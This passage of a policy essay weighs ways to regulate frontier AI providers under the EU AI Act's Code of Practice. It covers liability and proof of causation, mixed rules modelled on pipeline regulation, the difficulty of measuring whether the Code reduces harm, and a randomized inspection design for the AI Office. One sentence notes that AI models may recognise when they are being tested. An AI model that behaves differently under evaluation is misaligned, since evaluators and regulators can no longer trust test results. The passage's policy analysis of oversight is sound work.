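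Liability requires the least knowledge in advance, but it works badly when nobody can prove who caused the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little reason to worry that major AI developers would be unable to pay ordinary damages. However, it predicts that they will escape liability for many harms that arise from interactions between AI systems, because causation is hard to prove. In the hospital example, the victims might never learn which model the criminals used.

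Liability can strengthen a planning requirement. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common in the industry. If a company recorded a danger and ignored it, the record would be evidence against the company. This gives companies a reason to act on the dangers they find, but it also discourages them from keeping records of those dangers.

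Regulators can combine approaches. US pipeline rules prescribe a proven method of preventing corrosion, set a formula for the maximum pressure, and require each operator to plan how it will prevent damage from digging. For AI, the law could set fixed rules for isolating tests, require approval when a model reaches a much more dangerous risk tier, and use the Code's process for risks that nobody understands well enough to write a rule about. Coglianese and Crum also suggest stricter supervision where past performance has been poor, which could include approving a company's plan.

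### What this evidence can tell us about AI providers

No published study has measured whether the Code's process reduces harm. The studies of other industries make it plausible that mandatory planning helps when someone enforces it. They can't show how much planning would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, because they mostly measure frequent harms with known causes. AI models may also recognise when they are being tested, a problem food processors don't have when they test for bacteria.

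A direct study would take a very long time. Suppose the Code reduced the number of successful hospital attacks from six a year to four. If attacks are independent, researchers would need about 20 years of data before the change and 20 years after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also lack a good comparison group, because the AI Act applies to all providers with such models on the EU market. Meta did not sign the Code, but it would be a poor comparison because it differs from the signatories in many other ways.

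The AI Office could use its own inspections to test whether close inspection makes companies' assessments more accurate, rather than waiting for a catastrophe to find out. If it receives 72 Model Reports a year, it could choose half at random for a close examination of logs and test code, then ask outside testers to count the serious errors in each company's next assessment of the same model, in both groups. The comparison would tend to understate the benefit, because a company that learned from one inspection would probably improve its other assessments too.
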